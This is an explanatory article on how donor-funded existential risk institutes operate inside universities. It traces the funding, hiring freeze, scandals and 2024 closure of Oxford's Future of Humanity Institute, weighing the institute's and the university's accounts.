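# Conflicts between donor-funded existential risk institutes and their host universities

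## How a donor-funded institute works inside a university

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Candidates include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. A risk institute is a university research unit, funded mainly by donors, that studies such risks or closely related questions. A handful of these institutes have opened since 2005, and some of them came into conflict with their universities over hiring, fundraising, money and management. The best-documented conflict ended in April 2024, when Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, has never published its account, so most of the detailed evidence comes from the institute's side.

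The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the final report by FHI researcher Anders Sandberg (2024), describes a group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists whom the institute tried to shield from ordinary academic pressures. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also at Oxford, worked on unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. It opened in 2018 and closed in July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012.

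### What each side wants

A group of researchers with a rich donor could rent its own office, but a university gives it a name that journals and ministries recognise, doctoral students, libraries, colleagues in other subjects, and an employer that can sponsor work visas. A university's reputation matters more than usual when the subject sounds odd. Academic funders like a topic with prestige, a track record and a clear home discipline, and Sandberg admits that FHI began with none of these. Bostrom's 2018 poem about Oxford describes the institute's members as superheroes whose costumes "blend in with the scholarly gowns".

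A donor-funded institute brings its host university money, research and attention. Oxford says in *Donations and research funding* that it depends on outside funding "to a significant extent". FHI, with three salaried researchers besides its director, produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Humanities departments often struggle to attract attention, but FHI's staff worried more about getting too much attention than too little.

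The interests of a university and a risk institute's donor only partly overlap. The university would like money for teaching and research in general, while the donor wants work on one subject, often by particular people.

### The institute in law

A university is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts, employ people and go to court in its own name. An institute inside it is normally not a separate legal person, so it can't do these things in its own name.

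At Oxford the consequences follow from the university's financial rules, *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010). The August 2023 text is the relevant one for FHI's last months; the university has amended it several times since, most recently in August 2026. Under these rules all money receivable by the university counts as its income, and every bank account must be in its name. Authority to sign contracts starts with the Vice-Chancellor, who is the academic head, and the Registrar, who is the administrative head. It passes down by delegation to "heads of unit", chiefly the heads of departments and of divisions, which are groups of departments such as the humanities. A faculty is a body of academics in one subject, similar to a department.

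An institute inside a faculty is usually a sub-unit. Its director is in much the same position as a principal investigator, the academic who manages a research award and answers for it to the head of unit. The organisation chart in the University of Oxford's *Reporting structures* (2024) does not show sub-units of departments.

The institute and its host unit (the faculty, department or school that houses its researchers) belong to the same legal person, the university, so the institute cannot employ anyone or enforce its host's promises in court. The university employs the researchers, and the host unit administers their contracts and money. Hiring an outside lawyer requires a joint decision by the university's lawyers and the head of unit. A director who loses an argument with the faculty can appeal to the division or the Vice-Chancellor, but has little other recourse.

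### From gift to appointment

Suppose a donor offers £1 million for researchers at an institute in an Oxford faculty.

The director may seek a donation but may not finalise it. For gifts above £20,000, nobody may take payment or agree to conditions before consulting the Development Office, the university's fundraising department. Staff also check gifts of £20,000 or more against ethical guidelines, including smaller gifts that add up to that sum. If the money comes as a research grant, the Research Services office negotiates it, and the same threshold applies.

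Oxford's guidelines on gifts appear in the *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* of Christ Church, an Oxford college that adopted the policy from the university in 2020. Oxford must refuse money that it reasonably suspects to be the proceeds of crime. It must also consider whether a gift might limit academic freedom, create conflicts of interest or damage its reputation. Oxford will normally approve a donor it has approved before, but it can reconsider a gift it has already accepted if new facts come out. Staff must take particular care with gifts that depend on named people doing the work, which is awkward for an institute whose donors give because of who works there.

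If a pro-vice-chancellor, one of the Vice-Chancellor's deputies, thinks a gift may breach the guidelines, the case goes to a committee that can reject the gift or refer the decision to Council, the university's governing body. Under the University of Oxford's *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding* (2009), the committee's chair is either an external member of Council or the head of a college, and five members represent the academic divisions. Central officers accept approved gifts. The Gift Registry issues receipts for donations, and the head of Research Services can sign research contracts. The head of the host unit also has a say in research awards, because they must make sure the money covers the commitments that come with it.

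Donated money goes into a central account for donations, and the finance staff then credit it to the host unit's books. Most gifts to a risk institute are restricted, meaning the recipient may spend them only on the purpose agreed with the donor. Under the University of Oxford's *Accounting Guidance Notes*, a gift is restricted if the donor states in writing a purpose narrower than teaching and research in general, or names a sub-unit of a department. An internal email is not enough evidence of a restriction, and gifts under £10,000 count as unrestricted whatever the donor wrote. Each restricted gift has its own code in the accounts, and any money left at the end of the year carries over to the next.

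The restriction on a gift stops a faculty from spending the institute's money on something else, but it doesn't stop the faculty from leaving the money unspent. The donor's leverage is also limited. In its Donor Charter of July 2024, the University of Oxford promises to try to respect a gift's original purpose and to discuss alternatives if the university's academic priorities change, but donors' wishes do not legally bind it. A very large donor can negotiate more control. Under the regulations of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the donor's foundation must approve the dean's appointment in writing, though it may not unreasonably withhold approval.

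With money in the account, the institute still has no post to fill. The University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment* requires a business case, authorisation from the department, the division or both, and proof that funding covers the whole of the proposed contract. Local practice varies:

- In the Social Sciences Division, under the University of Oxford's *HR processes relevant to all staff*, a department needs a recruitment proposal form for any new post, refill or extension outside its agreed budget plan. A department in deficit needs one for every post.
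- At one medical department of the University of Oxford, staff from personnel, finance and the business manager's office must all approve a request before the advert appears.

Philosophy belongs to neither of these; it is in the humanities division. But across Oxford, a department or division can still refuse a post after the university has accepted the money to pay for it. The donor checks cover where the money comes from and what conditions are attached. Cambridge raises the matter of new posts early. The University of Cambridge's *Procedures for handling donations* (2025) includes their approval among the core procedures for soliciting and accepting gifts.

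Next, a central team grades the job, and the grade sets the salary range. The university can pay only on its approved scales unless a central committee agrees otherwise, so a donor's willingness to match a technology company's salary is not enough. Before advertising, the department should consider whether the job would suit an existing employee whose contract is ending or whose post is at risk. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment and selection* guide requires departments to give preference to people who need redeployment. A department may appoint without advertising in some cases, such as when an outside grant names the person.

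A selection panel then shortlists and interviews candidates. Its members must be existing staff, sometimes joined by an outside expert. The panel recommends a candidate to the head of department, who can reject the recommendation. The donor has no right to a seat, because Oxford keeps control of search and selection as a matter of academic freedom. The panel's membership affects who is hired. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early years, academics from outside the institute sat on its panels, and that some research hires had to show work those academics could understand.

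The last step is the contract, which a head of unit may issue only with written authority from the university's personnel department. If the candidate is foreign and no visa route fits, the hiring department moves to its second choice. Oxford's model timetable allows seven weeks from advert to contract. This excludes the business case, authorisation and grading, during which a slow faculty can cause far longer delays than a slow panel can after the advert.

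### Soft money and overhead

Existential risk institutes have relied mostly on soft money, which is income from grants and gifts that ends unless somebody renews it. Much of their income came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The institutes have had little money from their universities' core budgets, which continue from year to year, or from endowments, which are invested capital that can pay for a post indefinitely.

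Soft money leads almost automatically to fixed-term contracts, which end on a set date unless the employer renews them. Oxford's rules forbid giving someone on outside funding a contract longer than the funding, apart from a special open-ended type that the university can terminate. Sandberg describes dismissal at Oxford as practically impossible, so contracts of two or three years helped FHI by letting it take risks on unusual people and part with those who did not fit. By Sandberg's rough estimate, FHI offered an extension to about 30% of recruits. The same arrangement means that researchers have to look for their next job soon after starting, and that the university continually has people with a claim to redeployment.

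Restrictions make soft money harder to use. An institute cannot use a grant for one topic to keep a good researcher when the institute's interests change. In FHI's early years, its staff took on less relevant projects because money was short. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with loose conditions is more valuable than large amounts of funding.

Overhead is the share of a grant, or the charge on top of it, that pays the university for buildings, administration and services. At the University of Reading, overhead on a research project is a fixed sum for each full-time member of staff, according to the university's *Introduction to full economic costing*. Funders differ in how much of it they cover. UKRI, the main public research funder in Britain, normally pays 80% of a project's full cost, overhead included. Charities tend to pay only a project's direct costs, such as research assistants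 and travel, according to *Research funding*, a guide for staff at Oxford Brookes University. A host unit can therefore lose money even on a large gift. Oxford tells its units to recover the full cost where possible and, where they cannot, to consider how the shortfall affects their finances.

### An illustration: £1 million and six months

The figures here are round numbers for illustration, not Oxford's rates. A donor gives £1 million for three years, with a fixed end date. The university takes 20% as overhead, which leaves £800,000. A researcher costs £80,000 a year, counting salary, pension, employer's tax and travel. The gift then buys 800,000 / 80,000 = 10 researcher-years. Without overhead it would buy 12.5, and the host would have to find £200,000 for rooms and administration elsewhere. (Oxford has also charged a one-time levy on gifts since August 2024, currently 2.5% up to a maximum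 of £250,000. Here it would take a further £25,000.)

The institute plans to hire three researchers for the full three years and to keep £80,000 for workshops. Then approval of the posts takes six months longer than planned.

| | Hired on time | Hired six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Years worked by each researcher | 3 | 2.5 |
| Researcher-years in total | 9 | 7.5 |
| Spending on researchers | £720,000 | £600,000 |
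| Staff money left at the end date | £0 | £120,000 |

The institute loses a sixth of the research. If the donor agrees to move the end date by six months, the research is only delayed, which may or may not matter. If not, the director can return the £120,000 or try to hire a fourth person for the last eighteen months, which requires another business case, authorisation and panel. The late posts are also harder to fill, because the contracts now last only two and a half years and strong candidates may have taken other jobs while the faculty was deciding.

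Oxford advises its recruiters that "extra time invested in recruitment is never wasted". That is sensible for a permanent lectureship, since the department may employ the person for thirty years. But when a three-year grant has a fixed end date, each month that passes before the researchers start removes one thirty-sixth of the time available for the work.

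## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

FHI's funding is the best-documented part of its history, because its funders and the university published figures. Oxford has never published the terms or date of the freeze (the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions on FHI's hiring and fundraising) or the reasons for it, which makes it the worst-documented part.

Most of what outsiders know about FHI's last years comes through two people. Sandberg, who arrived in January 2006 and stayed to the end, warns readers that the final report is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for a magazine article and then for a chapter of his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025). The chapter, which Bostrom now hosts on his website, names some of them and quotes others anonymously. The philosopher who became the Faculty's chair in 2018 declined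 to comment to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with the short statement it had already issued. Ough's account is therefore independent but rests mainly on people from FHI. Some of them criticise Bostrom quite sharply, which makes it less one-sided than it might have been.

### James Martin's gift

In 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune in computing and written widely about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million. According to Ough, no one had ever given the university more. A small part of the gift paid for FHI. Bostrom had heard about Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and took his case to the university's Development Office. People at FHI liked to say that Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner. This story is hearsay, since Bostrom can no longer remember which dinner happened when and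 Martin died in 2013.

The first grant covered a few people for three years, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave the same initial term in its closing statement. The money came through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which funds research across Oxford's faculties. Sandberg recalls that Martin argued for FHI in person on visits to Oxford, and that the School was happy to support its policy work abroad. FHI also shared offices for years with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had similar interests. The institute therefore had allies inside the university besides the Faculty during this period.

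The School's last funding covered 2014 according to Sandberg's figures, while *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the Oxford Martin School's announcement of a later gift, dates the end to 2015. FHI and the School remained on good terms, but FHI had to find its income elsewhere from then on.

### Income before the large grants

Sandberg itemises FHI's early income in a note to the final report. These are an insider's figures, and FHI's accounts for these years are not public.

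| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| One private donor, as a supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| A small number of private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

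These sums total about £4.4 million, or £4.2 million if the last line already includes the £225,000. Sandberg also estimates that roughly 60% of the funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, which is consistent with either total.

But the list omits a European Union project on human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, and $1.8 million that FHI's researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. (Elon Musk's widely reported support for FHI dates from the same year and apparently came through the same round of grants. According to the Oxford Times, FHI received part of a £1 million grant.) The total for the first decade must therefore be higher than £4.4 million, probably by £1 million or more.

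The European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union, then awarded €2 million for a project on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty. Sandberg is the only source for the amount. A separate document from FHI's next major donor shows that the Council was among the institute's supporters by March 2017.

That donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set it up to give away their money along lines close to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), which explains the reasons for a grant of £1,620,452, is the best surviving snapshot of FHI's finances. Income and spending were each about £1 million a year. Most of the income came from academic grants, which arrived irregularly. FHI had £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, enough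 to cover about four months' costs.

FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant into those reserves and spend the rest on junior staff. The foundation expected the reserves to help with the problems of soft money. With more than a year's costs in hand, FHI could offer somebody a job before hearing whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher between grants. But the foundation had doubts about how much additional funding would achieve. Its impression was that junior researchers got little guidance from senior ones, and that a large share of FHI's most valuable work was Bostrom's own, which other donors already funded.

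### The 2018 award

Open Philanthropy made a much larger award the next year. In October 2018 the Oxford Martin School announced a donation of "up to £13.3 million", the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The donors initially committed £6 million and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's page on the award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, with $12,250,810 committed and the remainder "conditional on successful hiring".

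The award's maximum value of £13.3 million was about three times all the income in Sandberg's list for the first decade. Spread over three years, it would have given FHI around £4.5 million a year, compared with a total budget of about £1 million in 2017. The committed sum was worth over £9 million at the exchange rates of the time, still more than twice the total in Sandberg's list, but many accounts of FHI give the impression that it received the full £13.3 million.

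Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted. That fits the 2017 grant, which the foundation classed as general support, but the 2018 award had specific purposes. The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, and for hiring and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The award also fully funded up to eight graduate students. Nearly all of these purposes required FHI to bring in people, which it could not do without the university's agreement.

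FHI's training programme, the Research Scholars Programme, opened in 2018 and gave each scholar two years at the institute. By Sandberg's count, which leaves out interns, summer fellows and visitors, the staff grew from a director and three researchers to a peak of around 40 just before the pandemic. A floor plan from October 2019 shows Littlegate House, FHI's offices in the city centre, at its most crowded.

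According to Sandberg, "a large part of this grant would remain unspent" because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later imposed hiring freezes. Sandberg gives no sum, and neither the university nor the foundation has confirmed the claim. The unspent money may have stayed in Oxford's accounts, in which case the Faculty held a gift and did not use it for its purpose. Or the foundation may never have released the part that depended on hiring, in which case the donor kept its money and Oxford lost the income, including any share it would have taken as overhead.

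### When the freeze began

Three accounts give slightly different dates for the freeze. None comes from the people who imposed it.

| Account | Kind of evidence | Start | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | The institute's own statement, from 2024 | 2020 | The Faculty froze fundraising and hiring |
| Ough | A journalist's interviews, mostly with unnamed former staff on this point | Late 2020 | The university stopped all hiring, with brief thaws by negotiation |
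| A former employee | An anonymous witness, writing online before FHI closed | Early 2021 | The Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit in January 2021 and could not |

The dates can be reconciled, because a decision taken late in 2020 would first have affected the next recruitment round, when the former employee noticed it. The employee's own hiring also fits this timeline. FHI offered the job in late 2020, and the employee started in October 2021, among the last people to join. Presumably offers already made remained valid, or this was one of the periods when the freeze was eased. The Faculty and the university could both have imposed the freeze, since a post can need approval at more than one level.

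Universities in many countries stopped recruiting in 2020 during the pandemic. On its *Research Scholars Programme* page, FHI told prospective applicants to expect a new round in 2021 but warned that the timetable was uncertain, "partly because of the ongoing COVID pandemic". The former employee rejects Covid as the explanation for the later hiring restrictions. The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same Faculty, used the same offices and went on hiring long after FHI had to stop. A general pause might explain a few months of 2020, but it can't explain restrictions on one institute in 2022.

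There is also some evidence of trouble before 2020. Several unnamed staff members told Ough that relations worsened after the new chair arrived in 2018. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the magazine version of Ough's story, quotes Bostrom as wishing he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were piling up. An FHI veteran, also unnamed, described to Ough a 2019 brainstorming session about what might destroy the institute. Many people suggested administrative problems, and the veteran mentions the hiring freeze as one example. If the veteran has the year right, either an earlier freeze already existed or staff saw one coming. Sandberg does write of "hiring freezes" in the plural, but Ough also reports that the freeze of late 2020 came as a shock to FHI. Perhaps staff expected trouble but were still surprised by how complete the stop was. Most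 likely, conditions tightened gradually from 2018 or 2019 and a formal stop followed in late 2020.

The fundraising half of the freeze is less clear. In 2021, while the freeze was in place, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers, to be paid via the University of Oxford. Oxford may have made an exception, or the ban may have covered new applications but not a renewal already under discussion. The money doesn't seem to have done much good, since the Research Scholars Programme had still taken no new scholars well after the grant, according to the former employee.

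FHI's recruitment did not stop for lack of a donor willing to fund it. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to the institute, totaling about $20.4 million.

### Trajan House and the departures

During the pandemic, FHI left Littlegate House, and by May 2021 it had offices in Trajan House, a converted school building on the edge of the city. Open Philanthropy had recommended grants totalling $776,271 to Oxford and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity central to the effective altruism movement, towards the shared office. The Global Priorities Institute was also a tenant. The move put FHI among people who shared its aims and had similar sources of funding. Ough suspects that it did not help relations with the Faculty, which is plausible but a guess.

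People returned to the building slowly after the lockdowns. Unopened boxes stood in FHI's rooms for months, and senior staff came in less often. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation, and Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked more than 20 hours a day, left in June 2022. Ough writes that the staff had by then shrunk to its 2017 size. The Faculty replaced Singh with a part-time administrator on secondment, who covered a fraction of the hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its website sometime in 2022.

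An institute on fixed-term contracts shrinks quickly once it stops hiring. If 40 people have three-year contracts with evenly spread start dates, and nobody joins or gets an extension, about 13 leave each year and everyone has left after three. FHI's contracts ran for two or three years, so a complete stop to hiring and extensions in late 2020 would have emptied it by late 2023 without any dismissals. The real decline was less regular because the freeze was eased at times and some people left early. It is unclear from the accounts whether the freeze applied to extensions as well as new posts.

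Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of both the lead researchers and the younger ones. The former employee left for different reasons, first going part-time after a few months to work for an organisation with a clearer strategy, and later resigning over the lack of management and support at FHI and a wish not to be associated with it. This one case proves little about the other departures. But a freeze stops an institute from replacing people who leave, and showing that it also caused them to leave requires further evidence.

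The same former employee is the only source for the claim that the Faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022. When someone suggested online that this was a routine review of every department, the employee disagreed, citing conversations with colleagues and an email from the Faculty to FHI's staff. The employee never learned the outcome. The Faculty has published no report, and Ough's accounts do not mention a review. If the review took place, a report of it would be the most useful missing document, because it presumably set out what the Faculty thought was wrong some nine months before the scandals later associated with FHI.

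The first of those scandals involved Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and the most prominent donor in effective altruism. In 2022 he was planning to spend heavily on longtermist causes, meaning work to protect and improve the distant future. Staff from Trajan House, including some from FHI, travelled back and forth to his base in the Bahamas that summer. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, remembers the mood as "pretty buoyant". Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 (Ough gives October), and it emerged that he had defrauded customers on a vast scale.

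FTX's collapse removed a possible rescuer and damaged the reputation of everyone close to effective altruism. Its effect on the Faculty's decisions is unknown; Ough writes only that one can imagine the philosophers' displeasure. The freeze had begun two years earlier, so the collapse cannot have caused it. FHI's main donor did not withdraw either. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a £1.5 million grant to an outside charity for the office space that FHI shared, according to *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a grant record from Good Ventures, the organisation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give.

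### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent as a student in 1996 to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technologies. In it he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and said that he liked that sentence and thought it was true. He also used a racial slur in a passage about how most people would understand such a statement. Émile Torres, a critic and former supporter of longtermism, had found the email in the list's archive, and Bostrom published it before Torres did.

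In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and wrote that it did not represent his views, then or now. He said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it, though his word is the only evidence for this. He called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care deeply unfair and said it caused some disparities in cognitive capacity. He wrote that the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise and that he would leave the debate to others. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology together as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff also disliked the apology, and one unnamed former member called it insensitive.

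Oxford reacted within days. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, includes statements from both the university and the Faculty. A university spokesperson condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and announced an investigation. On 13 January the Faculty published a paragraph on its website that defended academic freedom of speech, said there was no room for hate speech in the Faculty, and rejected both the views and the language. The Faculty was also under pressure from its students. One Black student told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

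According to Ough, the university suspended Bostrom during the investigation. He was not allowed to contact colleagues or do any work connected with FHI. His staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, but an anonymous former employee told Ough that the university refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director. With Bostrom suspended, the staff of an already shrinking institute had nobody to speak for them.

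The investigation ended on 10 August 2023, seven months after the apology, and Bostrom returned to work. He has added an extract from the outcome to the page with his apology. In it, the university told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed the apology to be sincere. Bostrom chose the extract, and the rest of the outcome, which may include criticism, is not public. But Oxford has not disputed the wording, and the finding is consistent with the university's January statement, since that statement condemned the views in a 26-year-old email and the finding was about Bostrom as he is now.

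### The rescue plans

In FHI's last years, its senior staff discussed at least four ways to save the institute. Ough reports them without dates and mostly without naming his sources.

Under the mildest plan, Bostrom would have continued to direct the research while a chief executive took over management. This might have answered complaints about how FHI dealt with the university, but it would have left the institute in the same Faculty and subject to the same freeze. Another idea was to join one of Oxford's colleges, which are separate legal bodies that employ their own staff. A college could have hired people without the Faculty's approval, if it was willing to take on a large group of researchers funded by temporary grants and donations.

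FHI also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about transferring there. The move would have given FHI a new host faculty while keeping the Oxford name, the university as employer and, in principle, the existing grants. Of the four plans, this one came closest to solving FHI's particular problem. It failed, and FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged it. Ough reports this suspicion but cites no document or named witness to support it. A physics department might have had its own reasons to hesitate over a group of philosophers and AI researchers, especially one whose current host was so unhappy with it.

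The last option was to become independent of Oxford, but staff were reluctant because they valued the association. They had tried to get more freedom without leaving by asking Open Philanthropy to raise the matter with the vice-chancellor. According to FHI staff, this was poorly received.

Bostrom's remark about pulling the plug suggests that he now thinks FHI should have given up earlier. In 2019 or 2020, it still had most of its people, and an eager donor was funding it. By 2023, many of the people who would have made an independent institute worthwhile had found other jobs.

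### The closure

In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The closure statement and Sandberg's report both give this date, but both come from FHI, and the Faculty's own notice is not public. Some staff seem to have known little about what would follow. Hammond told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk in Trajan House and said he would have to return his computer. Bostrom was in the Alps, working on a book. He later described the news as a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

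FHI closed on 16 April 2024, and the university confirmed the closure. The remaining staff and some friends met in a pub, where the philosopher Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's earliest recruits, gave a eulogy. Ord called the closure "over-determined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause.

Oxford gave the press two short statements. In the one printed by the Oxford Times, a spokesperson said "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that, as a result, "the decision was made to close" FHI. The spokesperson also recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and predicted that researchers elsewhere at Oxford would carry on with it. In the other, quoted in the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and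 thanked the research team. Neither statement gives a reason, beyond the hint that the old structure was not the best one.

Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him in private was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He said he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university told him it had not. This account relies on Bostrom's word about a private conversation in which he had a strong interest. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted it, but that is only weak support because the university has declined to answer any detailed questions about FHI.

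The timing partly supports what Bostrom says he heard about the email. The freeze came more than two years before he published it, and the August finding cleared him before the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts. Still, the Faculty could have taken the scandal into account without saying so, and the months of suspension can't have made it more willing to invest in the institute.

FHI's side partly agrees with the claim about capacity. Sandberg traces the unspent money in part to the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring, and FHI's staff had complained for years about slow paperwork. Releasing one small grant took 308 emails. FHI's side disagrees with the university about what the shortage explains. By 2023 FHI was a fraction of its former size, so it should have needed less administration than at any time since the large grants began. A lack of capacity would explain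 the freeze in 2020 better than the closure in 2024, unless the Faculty was thinking of the work it would take to build FHI up again.

Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with different staff and a stronger emphasis on classical philosophy. Ough assumes it was meant to replace FHI. If so, the Faculty had capacity for a research institute on AI and the future, though perhaps only a smaller one or one it expected to be less trouble to run.

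## The view that university administration stifled the institute

Many of FHI's former staff blame Oxford's administration for the institute's closure. By 2018 FHI had a rich donor, plenty of applicants and the attention of governments, but in their view slow, rigid rules kept it from using any of these properly. Bostrom spoke of "a pressure to conform" and "a death by bureaucracy" in a statement to the Guardian, which the Oxford Times reprinted. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation". Carrick Flynn, who worked on FHI's administration, wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it" in an online comment on Sandberg's report.

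### 308 emails

The best-known complaint also comes from Flynn. After a funder had awarded FHI a small grant and the university had accepted it, Flynn had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached FHI's account within the Faculty. People at the institute jokingly used 308 emails as a unit of work, which they called "the Oxford". At five minutes per email, 308 emails would take nearly 26 hours.

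Both approvals came first, so checks on the donor can't explain the trouble. The only remaining step was to move money from one part of the university to another. Flynn doesn't say how large the grant was, how many weeks this took or what the emails were about, and some of them may have concerned documents that FHI should have supplied earlier. There is also no similar count for any other group in the Faculty, so FHI may have had the same service as the rest. Still, Flynn did the work personally and gives an exact number, so this is better evidence of slowness than most of what former staff offer.

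### Whom FHI could hire, and for how much

Restrictions on hiring probably did more damage than slow payments, since most of the 2018 award was for people. Sandberg reports that senior appointments were "nearly impossible to arrange" when the candidate's home discipline belonged to another faculty. The report doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a philosophy faculty has no obvious way to judge a senior biologist, and a biology department has little reason to vouch for a post it doesn't control. This was a serious limit for an institute working on pandemics and AI, although the political scientist Allan Dafoe did join in 2017 to set up the AI governance programme. Junior people had an easier route through FHI's scholarships, which went to doctoral students in law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology.

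Sandberg also objects to the demand for conventional credentials, typically a postdoctoral post at an elite university. He claims that in some cases this practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups, but he describes none of these cases. Universities usually defend formal criteria by arguing that a director who hires on an impression of brilliance will tend to choose people from familiar circles. FHI's early history gives this defence some support, since Bostrom, Sandberg and the engineer Eric Drexler, another long-serving researcher, had all belonged to the Extropians. Sandberg's worry and the universities' worry may both be justified.

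Former staff again cite Flynn as their example on pay. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who arrived as an unpaid intern, did chores such as looking after the coffee machine, and then took a junior administrative job that paid "next to nothing, because of university salary rules". FHI's donors could have afforded more. But the rules exist so that administrators with similar duties earn similar salaries, and a faculty would have had trouble explaining to its own staff why people in the donor-funded office earned twice as much. FHI still recruited Flynn, who bore the cost of the low pay. Few people can afford to start as an unpaid intern, so relying on such recruits also reduces the number of potential candidates.

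FHI lost at least one candidate because of hiring delays, according to an unnamed former member of Bostrom's team. Bostrom attributes the slowness to the way philosophers think about jobs. In this caricature, a faculty hires somebody to teach ancient philosophy and looks for a replacement when that person retires forty years later. The true number of lost candidates is presumably higher, since losing only one in nineteen years would be a remarkably good record. Even the true number would exclude people who didn't apply because they had heard how long Oxford took.

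### The Covid forecasting project

The most serious example comes from the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who normally worked on making AI systems do what people intend, switched to Covid for a year and founded a project called Epidemic Forecasting. Kulveit describes the project in *What we tried*, a post signed Jan K. Kulveit expected academic modellers to concentrate on prestigious clients such as the American and British governments, to rely on confirmed cases to estimate actual infections, and to give officials a single prediction when the officials needed to compare policies.

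The project asked forecasters with good track records to estimate unknown quantities, such as the real number of infections, in a few countries. Simple mathematical models extended these estimates to the rest of the world, and a large epidemic model then projected them forward. On a public website, visitors could choose a response, from no restrictions to strict ones, and see the possible results.

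Kulveit says the site had, for a time, the best worldwide estimates of actual infections, which were often ten or a hundred times the confirmed numbers. According to Sandberg, it reached 10,000 users a day. The team advised several state-level governments in Pakistan. It didn't have enough staff to take on the health ministry of a country of more than 100 million people, and turned it away. *Science* published the team's study of which restrictions reduced transmission.

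In June 2020 the team wanted to forecast the second wave. It already had estimates of how restrictions and seasons affected the virus, and forecasters who could predict when governments would act. Kulveit believed that a new dashboard could warn Western countries of later waves about three months ahead, though Ough describes a plan for the whole world. Kulveit and Gavin Leech write in *How we failed* that a large funder from outside effective altruism offered about $100,000, but Oxford could not accept it in a way that would let the team contract forecasters in time. Ough adds that the plan to pay outside software engineers was part of the difficulty.

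The team then tried to receive the money through a charity. But the funder could give only to charities it had vetted, and vetting would have been too slow and expensive for a grant of this size. No effective altruist funder was willing to step in either. The team never built the dashboard, and the second wave reached Europe that autumn.

Ough's version leaves out the charity and the other funders, which makes Oxford look solely responsible. Kulveit accuses both the university and the funder of inflexibility. It also isn't clear that the Faculty of Philosophy was the part of Oxford at fault. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020), an emergency measure to save money, required a panel to approve all contractor appointments from 21 April. Kulveit doesn't mention the protocol, but a request in June to pay outside forecasters or engineers would probably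 have needed the panel's approval.

It is also unclear why FHI, which had millions of pounds from Open Philanthropy, could not provide $100,000 itself. The conditions on its grants may have ruled this out. Or the problem may have been the contracts, in which case FHI's own money would have been just as hard to use.

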